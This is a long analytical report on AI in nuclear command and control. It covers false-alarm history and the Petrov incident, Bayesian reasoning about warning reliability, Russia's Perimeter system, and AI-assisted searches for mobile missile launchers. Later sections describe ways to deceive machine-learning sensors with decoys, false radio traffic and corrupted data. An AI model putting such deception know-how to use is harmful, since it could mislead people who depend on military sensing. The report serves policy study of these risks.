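Adm. Richard Correll replaced Cotton in December 2025. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that at the command's annual symposium in Omaha, he listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems alongside new bombers, submarines and missiles as part of a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation. He has also said that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional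 conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Tampa in August 2026 that AI, like social media and cyber operations, spreads the effects of a war far beyond the battlefield. If he expects every regional war to spread this way, he has reason to want more data and more software to sort it.

### A training tape and a computer chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers opened a threat assessment conference and checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. According to Hays, they never escalated it to a missile attack conference.

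On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip in NORAD's communications equipment sent false reports of incoming missiles to other headquarters. The reported number of missiles kept changing in ways that made no sense. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution, but the warning sensors showed no attack.

In both cases the fault lay in the equipment between the sensors and the screens, whereas in the Soviet false alarm of 1983 it lay in the satellites themselves. Officers discovered the faults because they could still reach the sensors another way. In systems that merge hundreds of sources, a common picture helps an operator notice that a radar and a satellite disagree, but if the program that draws the picture is faulty, every headquarters using it may see the same imaginary attack. The older, separate displays were slower to read but easier to check against each other.

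### When an alarm is probably wrong

Consider a hypothetical warning system that detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Most of its alarms can still be false if attacks are rare enough, as with warships in satellite images. How far to trust an alarm therefore depends on how likely an attack was that day before the alarm sounded.

If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, a million such days would include, on average, one attack and about 100 false alarms. The system would almost certainly detect the attack, so about 1% of alarms would be real. If the chance is one in a thousand, as it might be in a severe crisis, a million days would include, on average, 1,000 attacks. The system would detect about 990 of them and still raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly 91% of alarms would be real.

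In general, if p is the chance of an attack that day, d the share of attacks the system detects and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, the probability that an alarm is real is:

d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The next table applies the formula to other cases, with d at 99% for each system.

| Chance of attack that day | Warning system | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
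| 1 in 1,000,000 | One false alarm in 10,000 days | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One false alarm in 100,000 days | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Two fully independent systems, each with one false alarm in 10,000 days, both sounding | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | The same two systems, but one false alarm in ten affects both | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One false alarm in 10,000 days | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One false alarm in 1,000 days | 50% |

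Making the software ten times better at avoiding false alarms raises the chance that an alarm on a quiet day is real from 1% to only 9%. Adding a second independent system raises it to 99%, but about 2% of attacks are missed if both systems have to sound. Most of that gain disappears if even a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that affects both systems. Whether sensors share data and software can therefore matter more than each sensor's accuracy.

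The last row shows why alarms are harder to interpret in a crisis. Attack becomes more likely, but so do false alarms, because forces are moving, exercises look threatening and hackers may be interfering with networks. Hays's scenario of a first strike begins this way, with cyber intrusions and ambiguous heat readings before any missile is launched. If false alarms become ten times as common in the crisis, an alarm is as likely to be false as real.

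No sensor measures the chance of an attack, so officers have to judge it from context. They would ask whether the two governments are still talking, whether the opponent's bombers and submarines are moving, and whether an attack of this size would make sense. Two experienced officers might reasonably give estimates that differ by a factor of ten. AI could help collect the evidence for that judgement, but it could also lead commanders to count some of it twice. Suppose a forecasting tool raises its estimate of the chance of an attack because satellites have detected heat near the silos, and the warning system then raises an alarm partly because of the same heat. A commander who treats these as two independent signs will be too confident that an attack is under way.

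### Why rare events are hard to test

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so developers have no real example to train or test a system on. They have data from real missile launches, which are enough for recognising a motor or a trajectory. But they have to rely on simulations for the wider pattern of a nuclear attack, and these, like the PLA's synthetic data, reflect their makers' expectations of an enemy.

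False alarms are almost as difficult to measure. Testers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm to be 95% confident that a system's rate was no higher than one in 10,000 days. They can run old sensor data through the software much faster than real time, but this tests it only against conditions the sensors have already recorded. It also would not reveal that a training tape had been loaded into the wrong machine. Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and war games essential but insufficient.

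The Federation of American Scientists' memo calls for testing people and software together. It recommends that operators use the system in conditions as realistic as possible, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and that other testers attack it with corrupted data and known methods of fooling AI. It also recommends measuring how often generative models invent facts, using data relevant to the job. A model that does well on public questions might still do badly on classified reports about submarine movements.

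When the workshop met in February 2025, participants knew of no American guidance for deciding where AI could enter NC3, and of no metrics for comparing it with alternatives. Because the network was old, they saw an opportunity for the Pentagon to set limits while it was still designing the replacements. The memo proposes that Strategic Command and four other bodies write a common framework for assessing risk. Shanahan recommends a simpler step that would help even before then: requiring staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A president's advisers could then at least ask how the software had shaped those assessments.

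### More time, or an earlier decision

Cotton argues that AI can give leaders more "decision space". Suppose that an enemy missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and that the network needs five minutes to detect and confirm it, another five to assess the attack and gather the conference, and ten at the end to send an order and launch the missiles under threat. The president then has ten minutes to decide. If software halves the first two stages, the president has 15. Hays thinks that clearer warning data could allow a longer conference with more people.

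Faster software cannot help a radar confirm a missile that is still below its horizon. The time saved is also least useful when time is shortest. If a submarine fires a missile that takes 12 minutes to arrive, the other stages use up all the available time even after the software has saved five minutes.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop raised the more basic objection that faster analysis might encourage leaders to decide sooner, speed up the conflict and leave them with less time than before. In the example, the latest moment for a decision is still minute 20. Advisers could use the five minutes they gained to call radar stations, wait for more tracks or try to reach Moscow. But they may instead treat a high-confidence assessment and a ranked list of options at minute 5 as the signal to decide. A president who would have given an order at minute 18 might give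 it at minute 10, before some of the radar evidence has come in.

Cotton's example of options in minutes instead of hours concerns a different situation, because a president who can wait two hours does not have missiles about to land. Faster planning would let the president compare several options and send the poor ones back. It would also remove a delay during which an ally might call or an opponent might back down. Nuclear designers have sometimes wanted delay, and according to Hays they built the electronic locks on American warheads partly to slow the process and allow a last human check.

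The workshop's participants worried that governments might assume the worst about each other's AI, including that a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. A government that believed this, even wrongly, would have reason to act early in a crisis. Shanahan concludes that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

The Federation of American Scientists says the claim that AI gives leaders more time to decide has not been tested against other ways of gaining that time. The objection to this claim is also a prediction about behaviour. Exercises could test both by recording when teams with and without the software reach a decision, and how they use any time saved. Until someone publishes such results, there is no good reason to assume that leaders would use the extra time to deliberate.

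The case for speed is strongest when software helps officers identify false alarms. Outside a crisis, nearly every alarm will be false, and a program that quickly traced one to a training tape or a faulty chip could settle the matter before anyone called the president. If the program mistakenly dismissed a real attack, the United States could lose many of its silo-based missiles, but its submarines at sea could still retaliate. Mistakenly confirming a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Because that error is so much worse, it makes sense to demand much more evidence from software that confirms an attack than from software that casts doubt on one.

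Changes in policy could also give leaders more time, and workshop participants wanted officials to compare them with AI before choosing. A president who was prepared to lose the silo-based missiles and rely on submarines to retaliate could take hours to decide, a far greater gain than the five minutes software saves in the example. That choice would also have military disadvantages.

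## Russia's Perimeter system and its present command software

In the late 1960s, Soviet planners also considered launching on warning but chose to wait. A government commission recommended that the missile force absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives two main reasons. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, and the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders useful warning time. Podvig, a Geneva-based specialist on Russian nuclear forces, relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because few documents are public.

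If leaders wait before retaliating, an attack might kill them or cut their communications, leaving working missiles and nobody able to order their launch. Perimeter, which entered service in January 1985, is a backup for that case. Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand.

### From preliminary command to launch

In peacetime, the Soviet command system physically could not carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to send a preliminary command. When the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff's command centre would call the political and military leadership over a dedicated network. If they agreed to act, they would send the command from portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases". The preliminary command opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch, so Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it was not prohibitively high.

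The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders who were still alive could order retaliation or decide against it, for example if a single warhead had landed, apparently by accident. If nobody could reach them, a reserve command post could give the order, because the preliminary command had already authorised it. The post first had to confirm the explosions and establish that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

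Perimeter, strictly speaking, is one of the means of sending that order. It uses command missiles, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast the launch order as they fly over the country. Silo-based missiles that have survived the attack then launch automatically, without their crews going through the usual procedures. Later versions can also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers, according to Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*

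### Who turns the key

Work on one of the reserve posts, Object 1335, began in 1982 inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch investigated the site with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, and published the results in *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026). According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*, the investigators used about 2.5 million procurement documents and other public records, satellite images, and articles by Russian officers. They found at least 24 underground chambers and purchases of about 20,000 tonnes of steel.

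Podvig accepts that Russia has greatly upgraded the site, but objects that it cannot have reactivated a system it never switched off. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* reports that Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty. The steel is good evidence of a large bunker, but does not show who makes the decision inside.

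The best evidence for a human crew comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. He was the source for the American analyst Bruce Blair, who first made the system public. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, reports that Yarynich later clarified that the final decision belonged to people in a protected command post. A 1985 memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's defence industry department, supports this account. Belyakov complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention, which suggests that the system did not already work that way. Both sources describe the Soviet period, not the upgraded site.

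Russian media often call Perimeter automatic. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, did so in September 2026 when reporting on the foreign investigation. On the state news site Vesti, the military commentator Mikhail Khodarenok said that Perimeter would set Russia's nuclear forces in motion if contact with the leadership was lost. He was arguing that no attacker could escape retaliation, which would be just as true if an officer gave the order.

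A more credible account comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He has written in a veterans' newspaper that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. A person makes the final decision in automated mode, while automatic mode requires no further human decision once leaders have activated the system and the programmed conditions are met. Khalin is describing what the equipment can do, not how Russia sets it. Podvig notes that the automatic option already existed in the 1980s but says the Soviet Union never operated the system that way.

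The proposal in Belyakov's memorandum would also have changed when the leaders acted. They would have switched on the automatic mode at the start of a crisis and told the adversary they had done so. Podvig presumes this meant sending the preliminary command early.

| Step | With a crew | Automatic mode proposed in the 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary command | Leaders send it after a warning of attack | Leaders send it when a crisis begins |
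| Confirming nuclear explosions and loss of contact | Officers assess the reports | Equipment checks preset conditions |
| Launch order | Officers at the reserve post give it | Equipment gives it |
| Relay to surviving silos | Command missiles | Command missiles |
| Launch from those silos | Automatic | Automatic |

This kill chain is fully automated only if nobody has to act after sensors detect the incoming strike. Automating the reserve post would achieve this only if leaders had sent the preliminary command before then, perhaps days earlier, instead of in response to the warning. Khalin's quoted claim is compatible with either arrangement.

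Podvig doubts that the crew makes much difference, because an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on could be replaced by a wire from the light to the lock. Yet one of his own examples suggests that officers do not always follow orders automatically. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty Rocket Forces command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one division obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. But they were not under attack, and an officer who had just received reports of nuclear explosions would have much less reason to suspect a fault.

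### The case for a backup, and its price

Suppose a Soviet leader in the 1980s receives an ambiguous alarm and has ten minutes before the missiles would land. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, but if he waits and the attack is real, he may lose his life and many of his missiles. A reliable backup makes waiting more acceptable because retaliation no longer depends on his survival. He can send the preliminary command and wait to see whether any warheads detonate.

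One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought even these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. An enemy who knew this would also gain less from killing the leadership first. But according to Podvig, the Soviet Union never tried to explain its procedures to the United States, so it lost some of their deterrent value.

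The drawback is that retaliation may depend on sensors and on conditions set years before. A single accidental explosion near Moscow could satisfy two of those conditions by setting off the detectors and cutting the lines to the General Staff. Living leaders might choose not to respond to one explosion, and a crew might hesitate for the same reason, but automatic equipment would avoid launching only if its designers had anticipated the case.

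How long the preliminary command stays in force also matters. If leaders sent it after an alarm and cancelled it half an hour later when nothing had landed, the reserve post would have authority to launch for 30 minutes. Under the 1980s proposal, it might keep that authority throughout a month-long crisis, 1,440 times as long. False reports of explosions would have that much more time to coincide with a communications failure, and both would probably be more likely than usual during a crisis.

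Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No test could show that they had met this standard, and it does not clearly cover a launch by an authorised system acting on bad information.

### What Stanislav Petrov could decide

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites when a computer there reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough to produce a "missile attack" warning. The satellite system had formally been in service for only nine months.

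Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the picture from the satellites' sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the command centre of the early-warning army, the next level up, that he judged the alarm false. He knew the system was new and that false alarms happened. He also thought a sudden attack was unlikely even in that tense year, and that the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles.

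In Podvig's reconstruction, the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, before Petrov gave his assessment. This differs from a common version of the story, repeated by the Arms Control Association, in which Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Petrov's job was to evaluate the warning, and he had no authority to launch anything. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff all stood above him. Even if every one of them had believed the alarm, Soviet procedure allowed the leaders to do no more than issue the preliminary command and then wait for explosions.

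It is unclear how much difference Petrov made. In a 2022 post on his website, Russian strategic nuclear forces, Podvig called it certain that someone higher up would have recognised the alarm as false. In his 2025 paper, he says only that this was likely. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because nobody knows, and Petrov did not know, how those officers would have reacted if he had confirmed the attack.

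An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The designers had taken particular pride in having computers rather than people make the assessment. Petrov could correct the computer because he had the sensor picture as well as the computer's conclusion, and could consider whether the reported attack made sense.

People also introduced errors. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran training data on the combat computer to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China, and the early-warning army withdrew the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. The incident did not trigger the retaliation procedure.

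### Doctrine and the missing satellites

Russia's current doctrine leaves more room for acting on a warning. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that its conditions for nuclear use include reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies and, since 2024, reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off en masse and are crossing the border. They also report that Russia's silo-based and submarine missiles can launch within minutes, and that an order from President Putin needs a second signature from the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff.

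Podvig suspects the wording is partly meant to keep attackers uncertain. The geography that made launch on warning so risky for the Soviet Union has not changed, and he thinks the basic procedure is probably the same too.

The condition of Russia's satellites gives Moscow another reason not to rely on early warning. Russia lost the last of its older early-warning satellites in 2015 and began replacing them that year with a new system. Hendrickx's *EKS* identifies the system's satellites in highly elliptical orbits as a type called Tundra. Headlines in the *Early warning* archive on the Russian strategic nuclear forces website reported four working satellites in January 2024 and three in March 2025.

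NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) reports that by the end of 2025 Podvig thought only one of the six Tundra satellites still worked, while the system needs at least four. He based this on orbital data. Satellites in this kind of orbit have to correct their paths from time to time, and Nasha Niva reports that two had stopped doing so after March and July. The remaining one, Cosmos-2552, had missed a correction expected in November. Podvig cautioned that it was too early to write it off, and on 1 January 2026 his site carried the headline "Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet". A missed manoeuvre is indirect evidence, since outsiders cannot see whether the sensor still works.

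Without satellites, Russian officers would depend on ground radars, which detect missiles later, and would lose an independent check on the radars' warnings. The sensible response is to give warning less weight and wait for confirmation, as the Soviet Union planned to do. But leaders will only want to wait if they trust their backup command system, which may help explain the money spent on Kosvinsky Kamen. In a severe crisis, leaders who did not trust it would be strongly tempted to act on poor information.

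### Software for the front

Since the early 2000s, the Russian military has worked towards one automated system connecting sensors, commanders and weapons at every level. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* concludes that this is no longer a priority, because the war in Ukraine has shifted effort to smaller programs, each for a particular job at the front. According to the study, the larger project failed mostly for organisational reasons. The state institutes responsible for it are good at building missiles but short of software talent, and they still rely heavily on paper questionnaires to find out what users need.

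Svod, one of the newer projects, is a tactical system meant to give frontline units a shared view of the battlefield, not software for nuclear commanders. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced it in August 2025, and experimental deployment was due that autumn. CSIS could not establish whether Svod is a new design or a reworking of an earlier system that had unreliable data links and weak resistance to jamming. We count Svod as proposed because we have evidence only that a trial was announced, not that it took place.

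Russian units already use the Glaz/Groza artillery software in Ukraine. A drone operator marks a target on the video with one click, and the software works out its coordinates and calculates how to aim the guns. A fire direction officer sends the result to the gun crew. The drone operator then marks where the first shell lands so that the software can correct the aim. CSIS says this has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. People still choose the target and pass on the order to fire.

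Russian military writers want AI to do more for senior commanders, such as forecasting losses and the speed of an advance and proposing courses of action, while commanders still make the decisions. Their own assessments suggest this is some way off. They rate image and sound analysis at 6 to 9 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, but text processing at only 1 to 3, which means early research. Headquarters work largely with text. When planning and carrying out missions, commanders spend more than 55% of their time preparing, presenting and approving documents.

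CSIS does not discuss the Strategic Rocket Forces and warns that public information is a limited basis for judging how much AI is used in Russian command systems generally. The accounts of Perimeter do not mention machine learning, and its automatic mode would not need it, since the equipment only has to check a few fixed conditions. Machine learning would be more useful for interpreting satellite and radar data, a task at which the software failed in 1983. Podvig considers automating that task and the decision to send the preliminary command more dangerous than Perimeter's automatic mode.

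## The search for mobile missile launchers

Late in the Cold War, many Western analysts expected the Soviet Union's mobile missiles to survive an American first strike because they would be too hard to find (Long and Green, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, 2015). Several nuclear states still rely on this assumption for their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Specialists disagree about the extent to which better sensors, and AI that searches the data they collect, have weakened the assumption.

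An attacker can locate a missile silo years in advance and destroy it with an accurate enough missile. As accuracy improved, nuclear powers put more of their weapons on submarines and on launchers that travel by road or rail, according to RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) calls mobile systems the bedrock of deterrence in the newer nuclear states of East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East. In a counterforce attack, which targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, the main difficulty with mobile launchers is finding them.

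### Finding a launcher and following it

A satellite image shows where a launcher was when the satellite passed over. That is nearly all an attacker needs to target a silo, but a mobile launcher may have moved before anyone looks at the image. The attacker therefore has to follow it through darkness, cloud and woodland until a weapon arrives. The attacker also has to follow all the other launchers at the same time, because any it loses track of can fire back.

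Suppose sensors have a 99% chance of tracking a launcher through any given hour, and cannot find it again once they lose it. Of 100 launchers, they would still be tracking about 79 after a day and 48 after three days. Real sensors would find some of the lost launchers again. AI might help most with finding them, by comparing new detections with old tracks faster than analysts can.

AI can do less about the time a weapon spends in flight. Geist and Lohn drew on a RAND model that accounted for limits on sensors, image processing and weapons. A launcher could move before a distant missile arrived, even if the attacker had known exactly where it was, and the attacker might need several nuclear warheads to cover the places it could have reached. From close range, one or two could be enough, and conventional weapons became an option. An attacker would therefore need forces near the launchers as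 well as good software, and Geist and Lohn expect the opportunity to strike to last only minutes. A president would have to decide in that time whether to launch a disarming attack, relying on a computer's report that every launcher was in view.

In the late 1980s, a US research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use expert systems, a kind of rule-based AI, to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bomber crews to attack Soviet mobile missiles. This report classes the project as researched. In 2018, Geist and Lohn still regarded the recognition software and data processing needed to search for mobile missiles as "forbiddingly difficult". Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but it doesn't help if no satellite is overhead when a launcher leaves its garage.

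### The case that hiding has become harder

States have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by concealing them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that accurate weapons have undercut hardening and that remote sensing has undercut concealment. They conclude that nuclear deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas responded in the same journal, in an exchange published as *New Era or New Error?* (2019).

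Long and Green make a historical case for the same view. By the 1950s, American intelligence had located many Soviet air bases, partly by interviewing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners of war and German scientists. Yet most strategists at RAND at the time thought the United States could not find the bases in such a large and closed country. Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who knew about the intelligence work, complained that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences. Long and Green think later experts underestimated American intelligence on mobile missiles in the same way.

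In 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its road-mobile SS-25, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to threaten such missiles. The US government set up a task force, intercepted Soviet communications and began developing a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously. It cancelled the drone after the Cold War, before it entered service. Long and Green find signs that the interception had some success, but much of the evidence remains secret. Censors removed both pages on the National Security Agency's contribution from a declassified history of the agency.

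According to the same history, the programme aimed to give the United States the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the Soviet mobile force. An attack that met this standard against 100 launchers would have left 25 to 50 of them. That would have reduced the damage from Soviet retaliation but not come close to preventing a response. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

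The search for Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 is the usual counterexample to the claim that mobile launchers can be found. The United States and its allies flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green object that nobody had studied beforehand how the Scud force operated, that its crews avoided radio, and that pilots took few risks to destroy an inaccurate conventional missile. Sensors have also improved since 1991.

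These are good reasons not to predict future searches from the Scud hunt. But the crews' silence is also evidence that a force can hide if it gives up radio for couriers and telephone lines. Long and Green think a nuclear power would be unwilling to do this, because these links are slow and an attack could cut them. Its leaders could compensate by letting launcher crews fire without an order, but that would be dangerous. Even Pakistan, which faces strong pressure to delegate authority over its short-range nuclear weapons, had not visibly done so when Long and Green wrote. Concealment therefore conflicts with the "always/never" requirement of nuclear command, which is that weapons must always work when ordered and never be used without authorization.

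### One hundred launchers

Whether a disarming attack is possible depends more on finding the last few launchers than on finding the average one. If an attacker has probability p of locating each of n launchers, and the chances are independent, it will locate all of them with probability pⁿ and can expect to miss n × (1 − p). The figures below are illustrative and are not estimates for any country.

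| Launchers | Chance of locating each | Expected to escape | Chance of locating all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 500 | 99% | 5 | 0.7% |

If an attacker has a 95% chance of locating each of 100 launchers, five would still be expected to escape, and a single nuclear missile can destroy much of a city. A 99% chance cuts the expected number to one, but leaves a 63% chance that at least one launcher escapes. A state with ten launchers is in a much weaker position than one with 100, however well its crews hide them. This supports Long and Green's point that a counterforce attack with little chance against the late Soviet Union might succeed against a smaller arsenal.

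The attacker must also destroy the launchers it locates. If each launcher has a 95% chance of being located and an attack on a located launcher succeeds 90% of the time, between 14 and 15 of the 100 should survive. Raising the chance of location to 99% lowers that to about 11. Most of those 11 would be launchers the attacker located but failed to destroy, so better AI for searching would make little further difference.

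Counterforce planners might not need to find every launcher if missile defences could stop the few missiles that survived the attack. But interceptors can miss, and a leader would have to rely on them in their first real test, minutes after relying on the search.

### When launchers share a weakness

The calculation changes if the launchers' chances of escape are linked. Launchers of the same type are heavy vehicles that can use only certain roads, their crews learn the same habits, and they report to the same headquarters. An analyst who works out how one unit hides has probably learned something about the others. An attacker that has broken into the command network might learn where all of them are at once.

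Sensors can also fail together. Cloud over a whole region blocks the view of every camera above it, and one software update could introduce the same error into every image. As with missile warning, using several kinds of sensor helps only if they do not share a network or recognition program.

Each case in the next table gives every launcher a 95% overall chance of being located.

| How the chances are linked | Expected to escape out of 100 | Chance of locating all |
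|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 0.6% |
| Four times in five, each has a 99.5% chance; otherwise each has a 77% chance | 5 | 48% |
| 95% of the time the search finds every launcher; otherwise it finds none | 5 | 95% |

The average is the same in every row, but the chance of complete success rises from less than 1% to 95%, and the chance of disaster also rises. In the second case, one attack in five would leave about 23 launchers, and in the third, one in twenty would leave all 100. A cautious attacker would need to know in advance whether the attack would be one of these failures.

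An attacker that tracks launchers through a compromised network would find it hard to establish whether the locations are real. If the network's owner had discovered the intrusion and started to send false locations, the attacker would still see a consistent picture with 100 high-confidence tracks. It might compare the tracks with independent images, but then it would depend on the sensors that the stolen information was supposed to replace. The defender can make its brigades less likely to be exposed together by giving them different routines and separate communications, although this also makes them harder to train and command.

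### Software that helps launchers hide

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats the missiles and the search for them as systems that evolve in response to each other, so AI can help both sides. Participants in RAND's 2017 workshops, on which Geist and Lohn reported, disagreed about which side would gain more. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fake examples and another tries to detect them, disagreed and considered most machine learning inherently vulnerable to this kind of deception. Policy officials at a later workshop preferred attacking the sensors and communications links to attacking the AI itself.

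Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, extended the argument for the hider by imagining "fog of war machines", automated planners that would coordinate deception and corrupt the data an opponent learns from. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) develop the idea in another RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which includes hiding versus finding among the four. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, such software could direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and time movements for gaps in satellite coverage. The RAND report recommends that the US military make more use of deception.

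Combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Heitzenrater and colleagues infer that more computing power will not guarantee an answer in time. Approximate answers can still be good enough, as they are for delivery companies, which face NP-hard routing problems every day. They are less useful to a planner who needs to find every one of 100 launchers, so the difficulty matters more for a disarming strike than for ordinary targeting.

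Their other argument, that no program can analyse information its sensors never collected, is stronger. A launcher inside a tunnel may produce nothing for the software to interpret. However, the report is about warfare in general and does not measure how well anyone hides nuclear launchers. Edward Geist co-wrote all three works, so their agreement should not count as three independent findings.

Other RAND research found that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to American military systems than academic work implies, because they require detailed knowledge of the system and are difficult to carry out in the field. Combining different kinds of sensor reduces the risk further. The research also found that simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective, so a state hiding missile launchers would probably do better with covers, dummy vehicles and garages than with paint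 patterns designed to confuse a particular neural network.

Decoys use up the attacker's weapons and attention. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 300 decoys. If the attacker's software recognises 95 of the launchers but mistakes a third of the decoys for real ones, the attacker has 195 apparent targets. At two warheads each, it needs 390 warheads instead of 190, and it still misses five launchers. Stricter settings might reject most of the decoys, but would probably also reject some launchers. Several weeks of observation may reveal a decoy that never moves or never receives a fuel truck, so good deception has to imitate a launcher's routine as well as its appearance.

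Chinese forces are preparing both to mislead enemy targeting and to find targets themselves. Defense One (2025) reports that PLA analysts urge planners to study how an enemy's algorithms make decisions and then trick those algorithms into misidentifying targets. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment practiced finding targets by having its operators sort real ones from fakes. Neither the analysts' advice nor the exercise shows how well the Rocket Force hides its own launchers.

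Moving a launcher makes old information about its location useless, but a convoy on a road is easier to notice than a vehicle in a shed, and it may have to communicate, which can also reveal its position. A crew that stays put avoids those risks but is vulnerable if an attacker discovers the shed. The best choice depends on what the other side can see, which the crew will not know exactly.

### Submarines

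Missile submarines avoid many of these problems because seawater blocks light and most radio waves. Much of the search therefore depends on sound, and AI has fewer kinds of data to combine. Even so, the Cold War record is less reassuring about submarines' ability to stay hidden than many analysts assumed.

Early Soviet missiles had such short ranges that submarines had to enter the Atlantic to threaten the United States. On the way, they passed through waters covered by American listening systems, and the US Navy sent its own submarines to follow them, sometimes for a whole patrol. At least three times in 1970, an American submarine collided with the Soviet one it was following. From the 1970s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay near home, protected by their own navy, where they were much harder to follow. Long and Green argue that the US Navy could still track many of them.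 They quote an admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s and believed he could account for every Soviet submarine, though this was never tested in war.

China now has the same option. Its newest submarine-launched missile has a range of about 10,000 km, enough to reach much of the United States from suitable patrol areas, and the Pentagon has named the South China Sea and the Bohai Gulf as likely places to keep the submarines. China has six submarines of the type that carries it, according to Pentagon figures cited in *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (Erickson, 2025). If all six were at sea and an attacker had an independent 50% chance of following each, its chance of following all six would be 1.6%. But some are normally in port, where they are fixed targets. If only two were at sea, the chance of following both would be 25%.

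Long and Green's evidence on submarines is several decades old, from a period when the United States could exploit noisy vessels and favourable geography. It shows that concealment at sea can fail for years without outsiders noticing, but it doesn't establish that AI has made today's submarines easy to find.

### Reacting to a threat that may not exist

A government has to plan with incomplete intelligence about whether an opponent can find its launchers, and the officers responsible for them have good reason to assume that it can. Geist and Lohn therefore argue that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They add that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. The owner of the launchers might fear it while the system's operators overestimate it, and both mistakes make an attack more likely.

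The quickest response is to send launchers out of their garrisons early in a crisis. Dispersal makes them harder to hit, but it may look to the other side like preparation for an attack. Long and Green point out that American sensors would record these movements, which could create pressure to strike before the launchers disappeared. Each government could then take the other's precaution as confirmation of its fears. Giving crews authority to fire if they lose contact with headquarters would protect against an attack on the leadership but would also increase the risk of an unauthorised launch.

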